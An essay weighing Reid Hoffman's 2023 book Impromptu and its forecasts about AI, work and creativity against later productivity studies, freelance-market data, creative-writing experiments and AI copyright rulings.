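# Reid Hoffman's forecasts in Impromptu about AI, work and creativity, and the evidence since

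## What Impromptu predicted about work and creativity

In *Impromptu: Amplifying Our Humanity Through AI* (2023), Reid Hoffman, the American investor who co-founded LinkedIn, mainly argues that large language models can help people do more at work and in the arts without pushing them out. These AI systems learn from very large amounts of text to predict what comes next, and Hoffman writes mostly about one of them, OpenAI's GPT-4. He announced the book on March 15, 2023, in a post that appears in Marginal Revolution's *First book written with GPT-4?* (2023), and said the book was, as far as he knew, the first written with GPT-4.

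Hoffman means "written with" fairly literally. He had access to GPT-4 from July 2022, months before the public did. He types a prompt, prints the answer under the model's name, and then comments on it. Sometimes he agrees, but he also complains about generic advice and corrects mistakes. When GPT-4 credits his co-author Ben Casnocha with a book called *Bold*, Hoffman points out that two other people wrote it. He also picks the topics, sets word limits, trims some answers for length and at least once tells the model to leave out its usual caveats. He calls the result a travelog, "subjective and decidedly not definitive." Its ten chapters cover subjects from education to criminal justice, and most of the forecasts about jobs and art come from the chapters on creativity and on the transformation of work.

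Impromptu mixes Hoffman's writing with GPT-4's, which makes it easy to credit him with things he never said. Only his own sentences, and any GPT-4 answers he adopts in his own words, count here as his forecasts. In the pages on law, the suggestion that AI could bring lawyers more job opportunities comes from GPT-4. Hoffman himself says that AI could match or beat clerks and paralegals at some kinds of document work, and that it might cheer up an often unhappy profession. The bleakest lines in the creativity chapter, about cheap AI material flooding the market and human creators losing out, are also GPT-4's. So is the closing page of the chapter on work, because Hoffman asked the model for a conclusion to save himself the effort.

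### What Hoffman stood to gain

Hoffman had a financial stake in AI, and he discloses much of it. He says that he was one of OpenAI's original funders and, in a footnote, that he sits on the board of Microsoft, which had put $1 billion into OpenAI and had just announced $10 billion more. He is also a partner at Greylock, a venture capital firm. He praises Tome, which makes slide presentations, in several places and says that it is one of his investments. He does the same with JusticeText, which helps public defenders work through video evidence. Three pages near the middle of the book are mostly about companies he has invested in.

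Two interests are missing from it. Hoffman co-founded Inflection AI, a start-up building AI that responds to ordinary language, and he had sat on OpenAI's board. The Computer History Museum's *AI + Humanity*, the notice for a talk he gave about the book, mentions both. He said on a podcast, transcribed in Fortune's *Why Reid Hoffman believes A.I. should stand for 'amplification intelligence'* (2023), that he had left the board that year because he saw possible conflicts with start-ups that wanted special access to OpenAI.

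This gives Hoffman a reason to prefer forecasts in which AI sells widely and harms no one, but it doesn't make his forecasts wrong. He had also seen more of the technology than nearly anyone else making predictions in early 2023.

### A forecast that is also a recommendation

Hoffman's thesis, on pages 20 and 21, is that GPT-4 is a more powerful tool when people use it as a copilot than when they let it do all the work without oversight. A copilot is an AI tool that assists a person who directs the work and checks the result. The person adds judgment and creativity to the machine's speed and range. Used this way, Hoffman writes, GPT-4 "doesn't replace human labor and human agency, but rather amplifies human abilities." Throughout the book, he uses "amplification" to mean that AI increases what a person can do while the person stays in charge.

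Hoffman then qualifies the thesis by writing "It's a choice," and says he is writing to encourage people to make it. This makes his thesis both a conditional forecast, that people who use AI as a copilot will do more and keep their place, and advice to use it that way. The combination is hard to test. If a company fires its copywriters and lets a model run unattended, Hoffman can say the company chose badly without giving up his claim. A fair test therefore has to look at how often people and firms choose the copilot arrangement, as well as what happens when they do.

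Hoffman writes mostly for individual users of AI. But an employee who chooses to use GPT-4 as a copilot doesn't decide how many colleagues the employer keeps, and he says little about what happens when the employee's and employer's choices conflict.

Hoffman returns to the thesis in his conclusion (pages 218 to 221), where it reads even more like advice. As the models improve and require less from us, he writes, "we will need to demand more from ourselves." He imagines a future in which AI has created enough wealth to end poverty, with or without mass unemployment, but people leave their decisions to machines. He would not consider that a success. His idea of amplification is therefore partly a view about what makes a good life, and employment statistics can't settle that part.

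### Products that "amplify" and products that "complement"

On pages 150 to 152, Hoffman sorts his AI investments into two groups. Products that *amplify* human work make individual professionals more effective. His examples include Tome and Nauto, which warns drivers about hazards "rather than replacing human drivers." Products that *complement* human work automate specific tasks with AI to improve service and spare people tedium. These include Cresta, whose AI is meant to handle routine customer service calls and pass the hard ones to people; Nuro, which runs driverless delivery vehicles; and Aurora, which adds self-driving functions to cars and trucks.

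"Complement" is an odd word for the second group, because economists normally use it for something that makes a worker's labor more valuable. A self-driving truck may do that for a dispatcher, but it is a substitute for the driver. The usual terms are clearer: Hoffman's first group is augmentation (using AI to help a person do a task), and his second is automation (having AI do the task). He was backing both in March 2023, though his book's title and thesis were only about augmentation.

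### The forecasts, with their pages and deadlines

Most of what can be checked is scattered through the chapters, often in a single sentence after a GPT-4 answer. These are the forecasts that Hoffman makes in his own voice:

| Forecast | Page | Deadline |
|---|---|---|
| A copilot will be "between useful and essential" to most professionals and many other workers, and people without one will work at a great disadvantage | 5–6 | "Within a few years" |
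| GPT-4 is equally useful to beginners and experts | 6 | None (a claim about the present) |
| AI will become an essential tool for creative work of all kinds, and will aid creative people without replacing them | 51, 56 | None |
| Language models will make things up much less often | 82 | "In a year or two" |
| The threat of mass disinformation makes the elimination of journalism jobs much less likely | 90 | None |
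| New jobs and industries will appear, and some blue- and white-collar jobs will go | 111 | None |
| The sales profession will shrink, while each remaining seller produces more and probably earns more | 125 | None |
| Management consultants who offer only standard analysis will suffer | 129 | None |
| Dozens of companies will sell or go public at more than $10 billion each (he says this of his AI investing) | 150 | End of the decade |

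Only three of the nine forecasts have a date, and none of those three is about jobs. Hoffman also doesn't put a number on any of the job forecasts, such as how far sales will shrink, so evidence can show little more than whether he got the direction right.

His wording is loose elsewhere too. A tool that most professionals find merely handy would satisfy "between useful and essential." "Equally useful to beginners and experts" could mean that both gain by the same percentage, which an experiment can test, or only that everybody gets some benefit, which would be very hard to refute. The creative forecast is the firmest of the undated ones, because he commits himself with both "essential" and "not replacing them." He cites early productivity studies of writers and programmers to support it.

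Hoffman gave some of the missing dates in interviews. At a *Fortune* conference on AI in December 2022, three months before the book came out, he said he expected workers in fields from software engineering to medicine to benefit from amplification within five years, or by the end of 2027, and thought it could transform whole industries in as little as two (Koterbski, 2022, *LinkedIn founder and VC Reid Hoffman says 'human amplification' via A.I.*). He said amplification "doesn't put graphic designers out of business" but becomes their essential tool.

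By May 2023, Hoffman's window was two to five years, or between May 2025 and May 2028, a range he gave on two podcasts that month. On one, he promised a personal assistant for "any professional informational task," as Mollman (2023) reported in *A.I. will change 'any professional informational task' in 2-5 years*. Asked how much work people could hand over to such tools, he said it depended on the job, but was probably 50% to 80% for something like writing reports. He also said three hours of work would become 15 minutes, which doesn't fit that range well because it saves more than 90% of the time. On the other podcast, which Fortune transcribed, he said every professional activity would have a copilot in the same period, and he again used the phrase "useful and essential." He also said a graphic designer who can't use AI image generation will be like one who can't use Photoshop. That forecast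 is more demanding than the one from December, because designers keep their trade only if they learn the tool.

Hoffman gave a looser version of this forecast in October 2023, while speaking about the book at a museum in California. He expected that in ten years everyone would have a personal AI assistant for many parts of life, according to the Computer History Museum's *Humanity + AI*.

### Hoffman did not promise that no one would lose a job

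Hoffman predicted job losses in Impromptu, although the title and the description on his website of a future where AI is "not a threat, but a partner" could suggest that he had ruled them out. On page 111, he writes that AI tools will "eliminate some jobs, both blue- and white-collar," and he asks governments and business leaders for retraining programs and safety nets for the workers affected. He also predicts that fewer people will work in sales.

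One source of the confusion may be the December 2022 conference. The reporter, Koterbski, summed up Hoffman's hopes for the next decade as a "utopian future" in which AI spreads across industries without decreasing the number of jobs. Those are Koterbski's words, and they describe something Hoffman envisioned, which is weaker than a prediction. Strictly speaking, they are also compatible with the book, since an economy can keep the same number of jobs overall while many salespeople lose theirs. Hoffman predicted in print that some jobs will disappear and that new technology will create others, as he thinks it always has, but he never says whether more jobs will be lost or created.

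In May 2023 Hoffman went further, telling the hosts of a Fortune podcast that customer service would see substantial job losses because companies treat it as pure cost. If AI made each representative ten times as productive, he said, companies would keep a tenth of them. Yet he also said on the podcast that companies would not want fewer salespeople, which contradicts page 125 of his book. IBM's chief executive had suggested that AI could replace 30% of certain jobs, and Hoffman thought it far too early to say so. He suspected that the remark was partly cover for layoffs and hiring freezes in a difficult market, and he expected to see AI used as cover much more often.

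In the book, Hoffman says sales teams will shrink "because buyers only have so much money." On the podcast, he says they won't, because companies would happily take ten times the sales. Both answers assume that AI makes each seller more productive, but they differ on whether there is more selling to be done.

### Three questions inside "amplify, not replace"

Hoffman's disagreement with himself shows what is wrong with "amplify, not replace" as a forecast. It treats three questions as one, though their answers can differ.

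One question is whether AI raises a person's productivity, meaning their output per hour of work at a stated quality. Nearly everything Hoffman says about copilots addresses this question, and he always answers yes.

Higher output per person doesn't by itself determine the number of jobs. If a sales team produces 25% more per hour and customers buy no more than before, the company needs 20% fewer hours of selling. If customers buy 25% more, it needs the same number of hours as before. The outcome depends largely on what economists call demand elasticity, the percentage by which purchases of something rise when its price falls by one percent, and this will vary from trade to trade. So an occupation that is *exposed*, in the sense that AI could do or speed up a large share of its tasks, may grow or shrink. Amplification, in the narrow sense of higher output per person, can itself cause layoffs,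 as in Hoffman's arithmetic about customer service.

The gain can then go to workers as higher pay or shorter hours, to their employers as profit, to customers as lower prices, or to the companies that sell the AI and their investors, including Hoffman. His forecast for sales (page 125) covers all three questions: output per seller rises, the number of sellers falls, and those who remain probably earn more. He therefore expects AI to both amplify and replace people in that profession.

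Hoffman writes mostly about how AI will affect artists' output, and he makes no general forecast of what they will earn. His creativity chapter opens with a Grammy-winning musician who is terrified by the idea of AI songwriting until he sees that he could use it to write more and better songs, faster. When GPT-4 generated a paragraph on how a flood of cheap work could cut artists' incomes, Hoffman replied that "the good stuff will still be good stuff." He does concede that festivals and ribbons won't feed anyone and that creators will need new thinking about economics and policy. He also calls it a reasonable concern that AI companies train their models on artists' pictures without asking.

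## Whether AI made workers more productive

In *Impromptu*'s chapter on creativity, Hoffman gives one sentence of research evidence that AI raises output. He writes on page 56 that MIT researchers had just reported two studies in which AI brought "50 percent gains in productivity" to people who write or program for a living, and made them more satisfied. He adds in a footnote that the studies had not yet been peer reviewed. He doesn't name them, but they are almost certainly a trial of GitHub Copilot, a tool that suggests code while a programmer types, and an MIT experiment on business writing. Ethan Mollick, the Wharton professor whom Hoffman quotes on the results, discusses both in his newsletter post *Secret Cyborgs*.

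### Where the 50 percent came from

In a randomized trial reported in *The Impact of AI on Developer Productivity*, Peng, Kalliamvakou and colleagues (2023) hired 95 freelance programmers in May and June 2022 and randomly chose which of them could use Copilot, an AI coding tool. They asked each programmer to write a simple web server in JavaScript. The 35 who finished with Copilot took 71 minutes on average, and the 35 who finished without it took 161. That is 55.8% less time, but the estimate is rough because the sample was small, with a 95% confidence interval of 21% to 89%. The researchers paid more for faster work and checked the code only with 12 automatic tests. Three of the four researchers worked for Microsoft or its subsidiary GitHub, which sells Copilot.

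Noy and Zhang (2023), in *Experimental Evidence on the Productivity Effects of Generative Artificial Intelligence*, gave 444 marketers, managers, consultants and other professionals two writing tasks of 20 to 30 minutes each, such as a press release or a delicate email. Half of them could use ChatGPT for the second task. Those who could took 17 minutes on average, against 27 for the rest, or 37% less time. Experienced professionals graded the work without knowing who had used AI, giving the ChatGPT group about 4.5 out of 7 and the others 3.8. The version published in *Science* has 453 participants, a time saving of 40% and an 18% rise in quality, according to MIT News' *Study finds ChatGPT boosts worker productivity for some writing tasks*. The ChatGPT users also enjoyed the task more, which is probably where Hoffman's remark about satisfaction comes from.

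The two studies' headline figures measure time saved, which is smaller than the gain in output per hour. Writers who took 37% less time per document could produce 1 ÷ 0.63 = 1.59 times as many per hour, a gain of 59%. By the same calculation, the programmers' 55.8% time saving means 126% more programs per hour. The website UX Tigers gives the same output figures. Hoffman's 50% looks like a rough average of the two time savings. If productivity means output per hour, 50% is too low for both groups.

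A bigger problem is that the tasks suited AI unusually well. The writers didn't need to know anything about a particular company or customer, and nobody checked their facts. Noy told MIT News that the speed benefits could be smaller in real work, where people have to check facts and write prompts. The programmers were writing something that thousands of people had written before.

Trials inside companies found smaller gains. According to MIT Sloan, researchers gave Copilot to randomly chosen developers at Microsoft for seven months and at Accenture for four, and studied a staggered rollout at a third company. *Vibe Coding* (2026), a review of research on programming with AI, puts the gain at roughly half of GitHub's 55%. The gap is actually larger, because the company trials counted completed tasks while GitHub's 55% is a saving in time. That saving implies a 126% rise in output, more than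 four times the gain in the companies. In *How much does AI impact development speed?* (2024), another randomized trial inside a company, developers were about 21% faster with AI.

All these studies tested AI models that are now outdated. The 2022 Copilot trial used Codex, an early OpenAI model for code, and the writers used GPT-3.5.

### Beginners usually gained more than experts

On page 6, Hoffman calls GPT-4 "equally useful to beginners, experts, and everyone in between." Strong evidence against this came out a month after his book. In *Generative AI at Work* (2023), Brynjolfsson, Li and Raymond studied 5,172 customer support agents, most in the Philippines, who answered technical questions for a large American software company. Mainly in the fall of 2020 and the following winter, the company gave some of them an assistant, running on a GPT model of the time, that followed each customer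 chat and suggested replies. The assistant was a copilot in Hoffman's sense because the agents decided what to send. On average, they followed only 38% of its suggestions.

The company didn't assign the tool at random, so the researchers compared the change in each agent's output after they got the tool with the change for colleagues who didn't have it yet. Issues resolved per hour rose by 15%, from about 2.0 to 2.3. A small pilot in which the company chose agents at random gave similar results.

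The 15% is an average, and results differed widely between agents. The least skilled fifth resolved 36% more issues per hour. The most skilled fifth resolved no more than before, and their resolution rates and customer ratings fell slightly. Agents with more than a year in the job didn't increase their output either. Agents with two months' experience who used the AI did as well as agents with more than six months' experience who didn't.

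The most likely explanation is that the tool passed on what the best agents already knew, since its developers had trained it to imitate them. Agents seem to have learned some of this themselves, because those who had been using the tool still worked faster during outages than they had before they got it. This is good evidence that the tool amplified agents' abilities, though mostly those of agents who were new or struggling.

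In *Navigating the Jagged Technological Frontier*, Dell'Acqua, McFowland and colleagues (2026) found a milder version of the pattern in a randomized trial with 758 consultants at Boston Consulting Group. The researchers, who include Mollick, first released the results in September 2023. About half the consultants were given 18 tasks in developing and selling a new shoe. The researchers chose these tasks because GPT-4, as of April 2023, could do them well. Consultants with GPT-4 completed 12.2% more of the tasks, worked 25.1% faster and earned quality scores about 32% higher. Those who had done worst on a warm-up task improved most, but the stronger half also improved considerably.

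Beginners don't always benefit from AI. Dell'Acqua and colleagues cite a study of small-business owners in Kenya in which AI advice helped strong performers, but weak performers tended to do worse when they followed it. To benefit from advice, people have to be able to tell which parts to take, and that is easier for a support agent choosing between two suggested replies than for a shopkeeper deciding whether to change prices.

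*Generative AI in Action* (2026), a newer field experiment, studied customer service at the Chinese company Alibaba. AI improved the conversations between agents and customers but not the rate at which agents solved the underlying problems. AI also disrupted the work of the top performers.

If "equally useful" means that everyone gains by the same percentage, Hoffman was wrong. If it means only that everyone gets at least some benefit, his claim fits the results for consultants better, but it is still wrong for the best support agents.

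### Developers who were slower but felt faster

Helping people who already know their job well is a harder test for AI. *Measuring the Impact of Early-2025 AI on Experienced Open-Source Developer Productivity* (Becker, Rush and colleagues, 2025) reports an experiment by METR, an organization that evaluates AI models, with 16 programmers who had worked on their open-source projects for an average of five years. The programmers listed 246 tasks that needed doing, averaging two hours each, and the researchers randomly decided whether they could use AI on each one. When they could, they mostly used Cursor, a code editor with AI features, and Anthropic's models Claude 3.5 and 3.7 Sonnet.

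Tasks took 19% longer when AI was allowed. The developers had expected AI to cut their time by 24%, and after the study they still believed it had saved them 20%. Among outside experts, economists predicted a saving of 39% and machine learning researchers 38%.

The design has an advantage over the company trials of Copilot. Developers can complete more tasks simply by splitting their work into smaller pieces, but here they had to define each task before learning whether they could use AI on it. However, the study included only 16 developers. Their projects averaged more than a million lines of code and had strict standards, and fewer than half of the developers had used Cursor before. Becker and colleagues caution that AI may well be useful in other settings, and that later models might speed up these same developers.

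The mistaken belief may matter more than the 19% slowdown. Peng and colleagues also asked their freelancers to estimate the gain from Copilot, and their estimate of 35% was too low. Workers have therefore misjudged the effect of AI in both directions, so testimonials, including the many in Hoffman's book, are weak evidence of how much time AI saves.

Converted to the same unit, the main results look like this:

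| Study | AI | Time per task | Output per hour |
|---|---|---|---|
| Peng and colleagues, one coding task | Codex, 2022 | −56% | +126% |
| Noy and Zhang, business writing | GPT-3.5, early 2023 | −37% | +59% |
| Dell’Acqua and colleagues, tasks that suited GPT-4 | GPT-4, April 2023 | −25% | +34% |
| Brynjolfsson and colleagues, customer support | GPT model, 2020–21 | −9% | +15% |
| Becker and colleagues, developers on their own projects | Claude 3.5 and 3.7 Sonnet, early 2025 | +19% | −16% |

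(Support agents often handle several chats at once, so their output rose by more than the time saved on each chat implies.)

The gains in the table are smaller when the work is closer to someone's actual job. The occupations and AI models also differ, so the table can't establish that realism is the reason, but the company trials of Copilot are consistent with that explanation.

METR tried to update its result, but in February 2026 it judged the new evidence very weak because of selection effects, meaning that the people and tasks in the trial were no longer typical. This problem will probably get worse, because a programmer who relies on AI has little reason to join an experiment that may take it away for half the work. The 2025 trial also timed only the developers who wrote the code, so it would have missed any extra time colleagues spent reviewing code written with AI.

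Meanwhile, the models have changed a great deal. METR measures the length of software task that a model completes half the time, based on how long the task takes a skilled person. *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly and are getting harder to measure* (November 2026) put this length at up to 27 hours for public models, on new and harder tasks with checkable answers. It was about one hour in March 2025, during the slowdown trial. Developers in that trial worked on tasks averaging two hours, so they may often have given AI more than it could reliably finish.

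The slowdown is unlikely to have persisted after that change. But METR's measure covers what a model can do by itself when the answer is easy to check, not how much time a programmer saves on a large project with demanding reviewers.

### A person with AI against AI alone

Hoffman's thesis also requires that a person directing GPT-4 do better than GPT-4 alone. Most of these experiments can't test that, because they compare people who have AI with people who don't.

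Noy and Zhang also had their graders mark ChatGPT's raw answers, and the professionals who used ChatGPT scored no higher than ChatGPT did alone. Of those professionals, 68% said they had submitted its first answer unedited. On average, people spent only three minutes on the task after pasting in a large block of text. Noy and Zhang conclude that ChatGPT mainly replaced effort and did little to complement skill. This is awkward for Hoffman, who introduces the research as support for the view that AI aids writers without replacing them. However, the tasks gave the professionals no inside knowledge they could have used to improve ChatGPT's answers.

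In the second half of the consulting experiment, consultants did worse with AI than without it. Dell'Acqua and colleagues gave 373 consultants a business case with a spreadsheet and interview notes, and asked which of a company's brands had the most potential for growth. They designed the task so that GPT-4 would reach the wrong answer if someone simply pasted in the materials. Of the consultants without AI, 84.5% answered correctly, compared with 70.6% of those with GPT-4 and 60% of those with GPT-4 and a short training in how to prompt it.

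The consultants usually corrected the AI's mistakes, but they would have done better without it. Graders who didn't know the right answer also found the AI-assisted recommendations more coherent and persuasive, even when the recommendations were wrong, which makes such mistakes harder for a manager to catch. This was a single task, chosen to be difficult for a 2023 model, so it doesn't establish how often the problem arises in consultants' ordinary work, and newer models may well solve the task.

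Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone published a meta-analysis in 2024 that statistically combined the results of more than 100 experiments. According to Brynjolfsson and colleagues, it found that people working with AI did worse on average than whichever of the two did better alone. Dell'Acqua and colleagues note from the same research that AI tends to help more with producing ideas and content than with making judgments and decisions. That is mildly encouraging for Hoffman's chapter on creativity, and less so for lawyers and managers. All the experiments predate today's models.

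As models improve, the copilot arrangement becomes harder to justify on performance alone. In its November 2026 report, METR found that models usually match or beat the skilled humans it tested on its coding and optimization tasks. A person supervising such a model has to add something it lacks, such as knowledge of what the customer wants, or catch its errors, which are becoming rarer and more plausible.

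By October 2026, AI wrote most of the production code at Google DeepMind, but about 88% of code changes needed a human to steer or contribute, according to Decrypt's *Google Says AI Isn't Building Itself Yet* (October 2026). This supports Hoffman's picture of how people work with AI, especially since the company has a strong incentive to automate. It is weaker evidence that the human makes the code better, because a change counts toward the 88% whether the programmer rewrote half of it or typed one instruction.

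### Many users, few reported profits

AI has reached many workplaces, though most employees use it lightly or not at all. Gallup reported in *How AI Is Changing the Way Employees Spend Time at Work* (November 2026) that 53% of US employees said they used AI at work at least a few times a year in the third quarter of 2026, and 16% said they used it daily. AI is hardly essential to the job for someone who uses it only a few times a year. However, these figures cover all employees, and Hoffman's forecast was mainly about professionals, who are more likely than other employees to use AI.

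AI's effect on company profits is harder to see. McKinsey's *The state of AI in 2026* (August 2026) found that the share of companies reporting any effect of AI on operating profit (revenue minus the costs of running the business) was unchanged at 37%. This figure relies on companies' own reports and counts even tiny effects.

This doesn't contradict the experiments, partly because a task is only part of a job. Suppose an employee spends 10 hours of a 40-hour week writing, and AI cuts that time by 40%. Output per hour of writing rises by 67%, but the employee saves only four hours, or 10% of the week. Any time spent checking the AI's work reduces that saving.

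Employers may never see some of the time AI saves, because workers can hide their use of it and keep that time for themselves. In an informal Twitter poll that Mollick describes in *Secret Cyborgs*, more than half of the people who used generative AI said they did so without telling anyone, at least some of the time. Even when a company does capture the savings, its competitors can usually buy the same tools, and competition may then lower prices, which benefits customers but leaves profits unchanged.

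Short experiments also leave out some costs. The support company in Brynjolfsson's study had to buy licenses, send every agent to a three-hour training session and stop adding users when it reached the limit in its contract. Its agents then resolved 15% more issues per hour, so the same number of customer problems took about 13% fewer hours of work. But if the company kept paying for the same hours, its wage bill didn't fall, and it also had to pay for the software. To profit from the faster work, it would have to cut hours or give the agents other work that customers would pay for.

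## Whether artists and writers gained

Hoffman's chapter on creativity (pages 46 to 65) depends heavily on two anecdotes. In the first, Hoffman tells a Grammy-winning musician that software can already write a passable song in the style of John Lennon, though not the next "Imagine." He then asks the musician to imagine that Lennon had the tool. Lennon could ask for three or four attempts at a song about mutual love, keep a rhyme from one and ten good seconds from another, and build something better out of them. The musician, who hasn't tried the software, likes the idea.

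The second anecdote is better evidence because the friend, an experienced TV and magazine writer, had used GPT-4. He asked it for a scene in which an engaged woman hides a secret from her fiancé. He found the dialogue "laughably bad," and the secret seemed to be another man, Paul. So he prompted it again, ruling out an affair, a hidden relative, an old boyfriend and a colleague. In the new version, Paul had given her a kidney and now needed a transplant himself. The friend thought this was a serviceable start for a film.

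The friend got his twist because he recognized the first answer, an affair, as a cliché and ruled it out. A less experienced writer might have kept it. The friend also had GPT-4 outline a season of a TV show he was developing. It gave him some ideas, but he found the outline too obvious to use, an "averaged-out amalgam" of existing series.

GPT-4's answers in the chapter also predict bland and repetitive culture, as well as the flooded market and lower incomes. Hoffman insists that good work will still be good, and on page 63 he compares AI with photography. He grants that photography surely disrupted some painters' careers, but says that painters and photographers have both done incredible work since.

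That comparison is stronger evidence that art benefits from new technology than that artists do. A painter of miniature portraits who lost his customers in the 1850s gained nothing from the great paintings of the 1880s. AI's effects on the quality of creative work and on creative workers' incomes therefore need separate tests.

### Better stories that resemble each other

*Generative AI enhances individual creativity but reduces the collective diversity of novel content* (Doshi and Hauser, 2024) reports an experiment close to the screenwriter's anecdote. Doshi and Hauser asked 293 people to write an eight-sentence story and randomly gave them no AI help, one story idea from GPT-4, or up to five. Another 600 people rated the stories. Stories by writers who could see up to five ideas scored about 8% higher for novelty and 9% higher for usefulness, which included how publishable the story seemed,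 than those written without AI.

The gains went mostly to people who had scored poorly on a separate test of creativity, while the most creative writers gained almost nothing. The same pattern appeared in customer support, and it fits poorly with Hoffman's example of a musician at the top of his field.

Doshi and Hauser also found that stories written with AI ideas were roughly 10% more similar to one another than those written without. Each writer had a reason to use the AI, but readers of the whole collection got less variety. This supports GPT-4's warning about sameness, at least on a small scale. But the writers were mostly amateurs and could not reply to the model, whereas Hoffman's friend did so to move past the obvious idea.

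*Readers Prefer Outputs of AI Trained on Copyrighted Books over Expert Human Writers* (2025), by Chakrabarty, Ginsburg and Dhillon, tests whether the prose is still terrible. The researchers had AI models and writers with graduate training in creative writing imitate 50 award-winning authors in passages of up to 450 words. Then 159 readers compared the passages without knowing who or what had written them. When the models worked only from a prompt, expert readers strongly preferred the human writing. Their odds of choosing the AI passage for quality were about an eighth of their odds of choosing the human one.

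The researchers then trained ChatGPT further on each author's complete works, and the result reversed. Experts now favored the AI passages, by odds of almost two to one for quality and eight to one for likeness to the author's style. The extra training and the writing cost a median of $81 per author. The passages were only 450 words long, and a novel would still need someone to supply a plot and do the editing. But the prediction that "the good stuff will still be good stuff" is less comforting if readers prefer a cheap imitation.

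### Freelancers lost work, and good reviews didn't protect them

The best early evidence on income comes from freelancing websites, because they record every job. *The Short-Term Effects of Generative Artificial Intelligence on Employment* (Hui, Reshef and Zhou, 2024) used data from one of them, Upwork. It compared freelancers in occupations that ChatGPT affected strongly, such as copyediting, with freelancers in less affected ones, before and after ChatGPT's release in November 2022. The strongly affected freelancers got 2% fewer jobs a month and earned 5.2% less. The paper found a similar pattern among freelancers who work with images after the release of the image generators DALL-E 2 and Midjourney.

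Hui and colleagues found that freelancers with strong records were no safer than others, and there were signs that the top freelancers lost more. This is the most direct evidence against Hoffman's reply to GPT-4. He could fairly answer that he meant "true artists," and that people on Upwork mostly sell product descriptions and logos, but many artists and writers rely on that kind of work for income.

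*Who Is AI Replacing?* (Demirci, Hannane and Zhu, 2025) found a much larger drop, using more than a million job posts from a freelancing platform between July 2021 and July 2023. Within eight months of ChatGPT's release, posts for writing, coding and similar work had fallen 21% relative to posts for manual-intensive work, and writing posts had fallen the most. Posts for image creation fell 17% after image generators came out. The remaining posts were somewhat more complex and paid slightly better, so freelancers who won them may have gained, though each post also attracted more bidders.

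The two estimates differ partly because Demirci and colleagues counted jobs on offer, whereas Hui and colleagues followed the work that individual freelancers got. If some people stop freelancing, the rest share the remaining jobs, so jobs per freelancer fall by less than total jobs.

Neither study can show what happened to a freelancer's total income, because people may find clients elsewhere. Both assume that the affected and unaffected jobs would otherwise have followed the same trend, which is a strong assumption for the years just after the pandemic. Both studies' data end before today's much better models, so they are probably a poor guide to the size of the effect now.

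Goldberg and Lam (2025), in *Generative AI in Equilibrium*, studied a stock image site that began to admit AI images. The number of images for sale rose sharply and buyers got more choice, while sellers who didn't use AI pulled back. Buyers gained, and so did the people selling AI images. Hoffman could count those sellers as creators whom AI amplified, but they are often not the people who made a living from pictures before.

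AI-generated music is now abundant, but it has drawn few listeners. The streaming service Deezer said in January 2026 that it was receiving about 60,000 fully AI-generated tracks a day, 39% of all the music delivered to it. Late in 2025 it had estimated that such tracks made up around 0.5% of streams, and it considered most of those streams fraudulent, with bots playing the songs to collect royalties. So GPT-4 was right about supply, but the effect on musicians' streaming income looks small so far. These figures don't cover composers who lose commissions for advertisements or background music.

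Illustrators and translators report worse effects. In a 2024 survey by the Society of Authors, a British trade union, 26% of illustrators and 36% of translators said they had already lost work to generative AI. People who have lost work are probably more likely to answer such a survey, and they can't always know why a client stopped hiring them. But the freelance studies, which don't rely on self-reports, also suggest that work was lost.

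### Glaze did not hold up

For artists who don't want AI to learn from their work without permission, Hoffman points on page 62 to Glaze, a free tool from Ben Zhao's team at the University of Chicago. Glaze changes an image in ways that people barely notice but that mislead a model about the image's style. An image generator trained on altered pictures by Karla Ortiz, an artist quoted in the book, would mix her style with Jackson Pollock's.

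Hönig, Rando and colleagues (2024) tested Glaze and similar tools in *Adversarial Perturbations Cannot Reliably Protect Artists From Generative AI*. Simple methods, such as adding noise to a picture and then enlarging it with standard software, removed enough of the mask for a model to learn the style. Zhao's team has updated Glaze, but an update can't protect a picture that an imitator has already downloaded and can keep until a better attack appears. Glaze may still deter people who don't want to put in the effort to break it, but it can't protect pictures that AI companies collected before it existed.

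### What a court has to decide about training

Companies normally copy whole works to train a model, and copying without permission infringes copyright unless an exception applies. In the United States the main exception is fair use, which judges decide by weighing four factors: the purpose of the use, the nature of the original, how much the user took, and the effect on the market for the original. The AI cases depend mostly on purpose and market effect. Purpose counts in the developer's favor if it is "transformative," meaning roughly that the use does something new instead of serving as a substitute for the original.

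Developers argue that training AI on copyrighted work is about as transformative as a use can be. Google compared it to an art student "taking inspiration from walking through a gallery" in a June 2026 policy paper quoted in PYMNTS's *Courts Split on Whether AI Training Is Fair Use* (2026). On this view, artists should object to outputs that copy a particular picture, not to the training itself. The comparison is strongest on style, which copyright has never protected, and weaker on scale, since no art student can produce a million pictures a day.

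### Bartz v. Anthropic

In 2024 the thriller writer Andrea Bartz and two other authors sued Anthropic, which had taken millions of books from pirate websites. In June 2025 Judge William Alsup held that training on copyrighted books was fair use but building a library of pirated ones was not, as the headline of Techdirt's *Judge Alsup* (2025) indicates.

Anthropic then settled for $1.5 billion, and a judge gave final approval on July 20, 2026. According to ABC News' *Judge approves a $1.5B Anthropic settlement over pirated books* (2026), the deal covers more than 482,000 books at about $3,000 each, and authors or publishers have claimed 91% of them. The official website, Anthropic Copyright Settlement, lists the first payments for the week of November 23, 2026, at about 70% of each award.

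The damages a jury could have awarded may explain why the company paid so much after winning on training. US law allows $750 to $150,000 per work, with the top of the range reserved for willful infringement. For 482,000 books, the total could have been anywhere from about $360 million to $72 billion.

The authors gain from the payment, but it compensates them for piracy, not for training. Under Alsup's reasoning, a company can buy and scan one copy of each book, train on all of them, and owe the authors nothing more. The settlement also sets no precedent and doesn't help illustrators or musicians.

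### Kadrey v. Meta and the flooded market

Two days after Alsup's ruling, Judge Vince Chhabria also ruled for the developer in a similar case, brought by thirteen authors over Meta's Llama models. According to PayAuthors' *Kadrey v. Meta* (2026), he found Meta's use highly transformative, so the plaintiffs had to win decisively on market effect, but they had put no evidence of market harm in the record.

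But Chhabria also explained how other authors might win. His theory, now called market dilution, is that a model trained on novels can help produce so many competing novels that the originals sell less, even if no output copies a sentence from any of them. GPT-4 gives a similar warning on page 49 of *Impromptu*. Chhabria thought this effect could often make unlicensed training illegal. Alsup, who reached the same result in his own case, had rejected the idea, comparing it to a complaint that teaching schoolchildren to write well creates more competition for authors.

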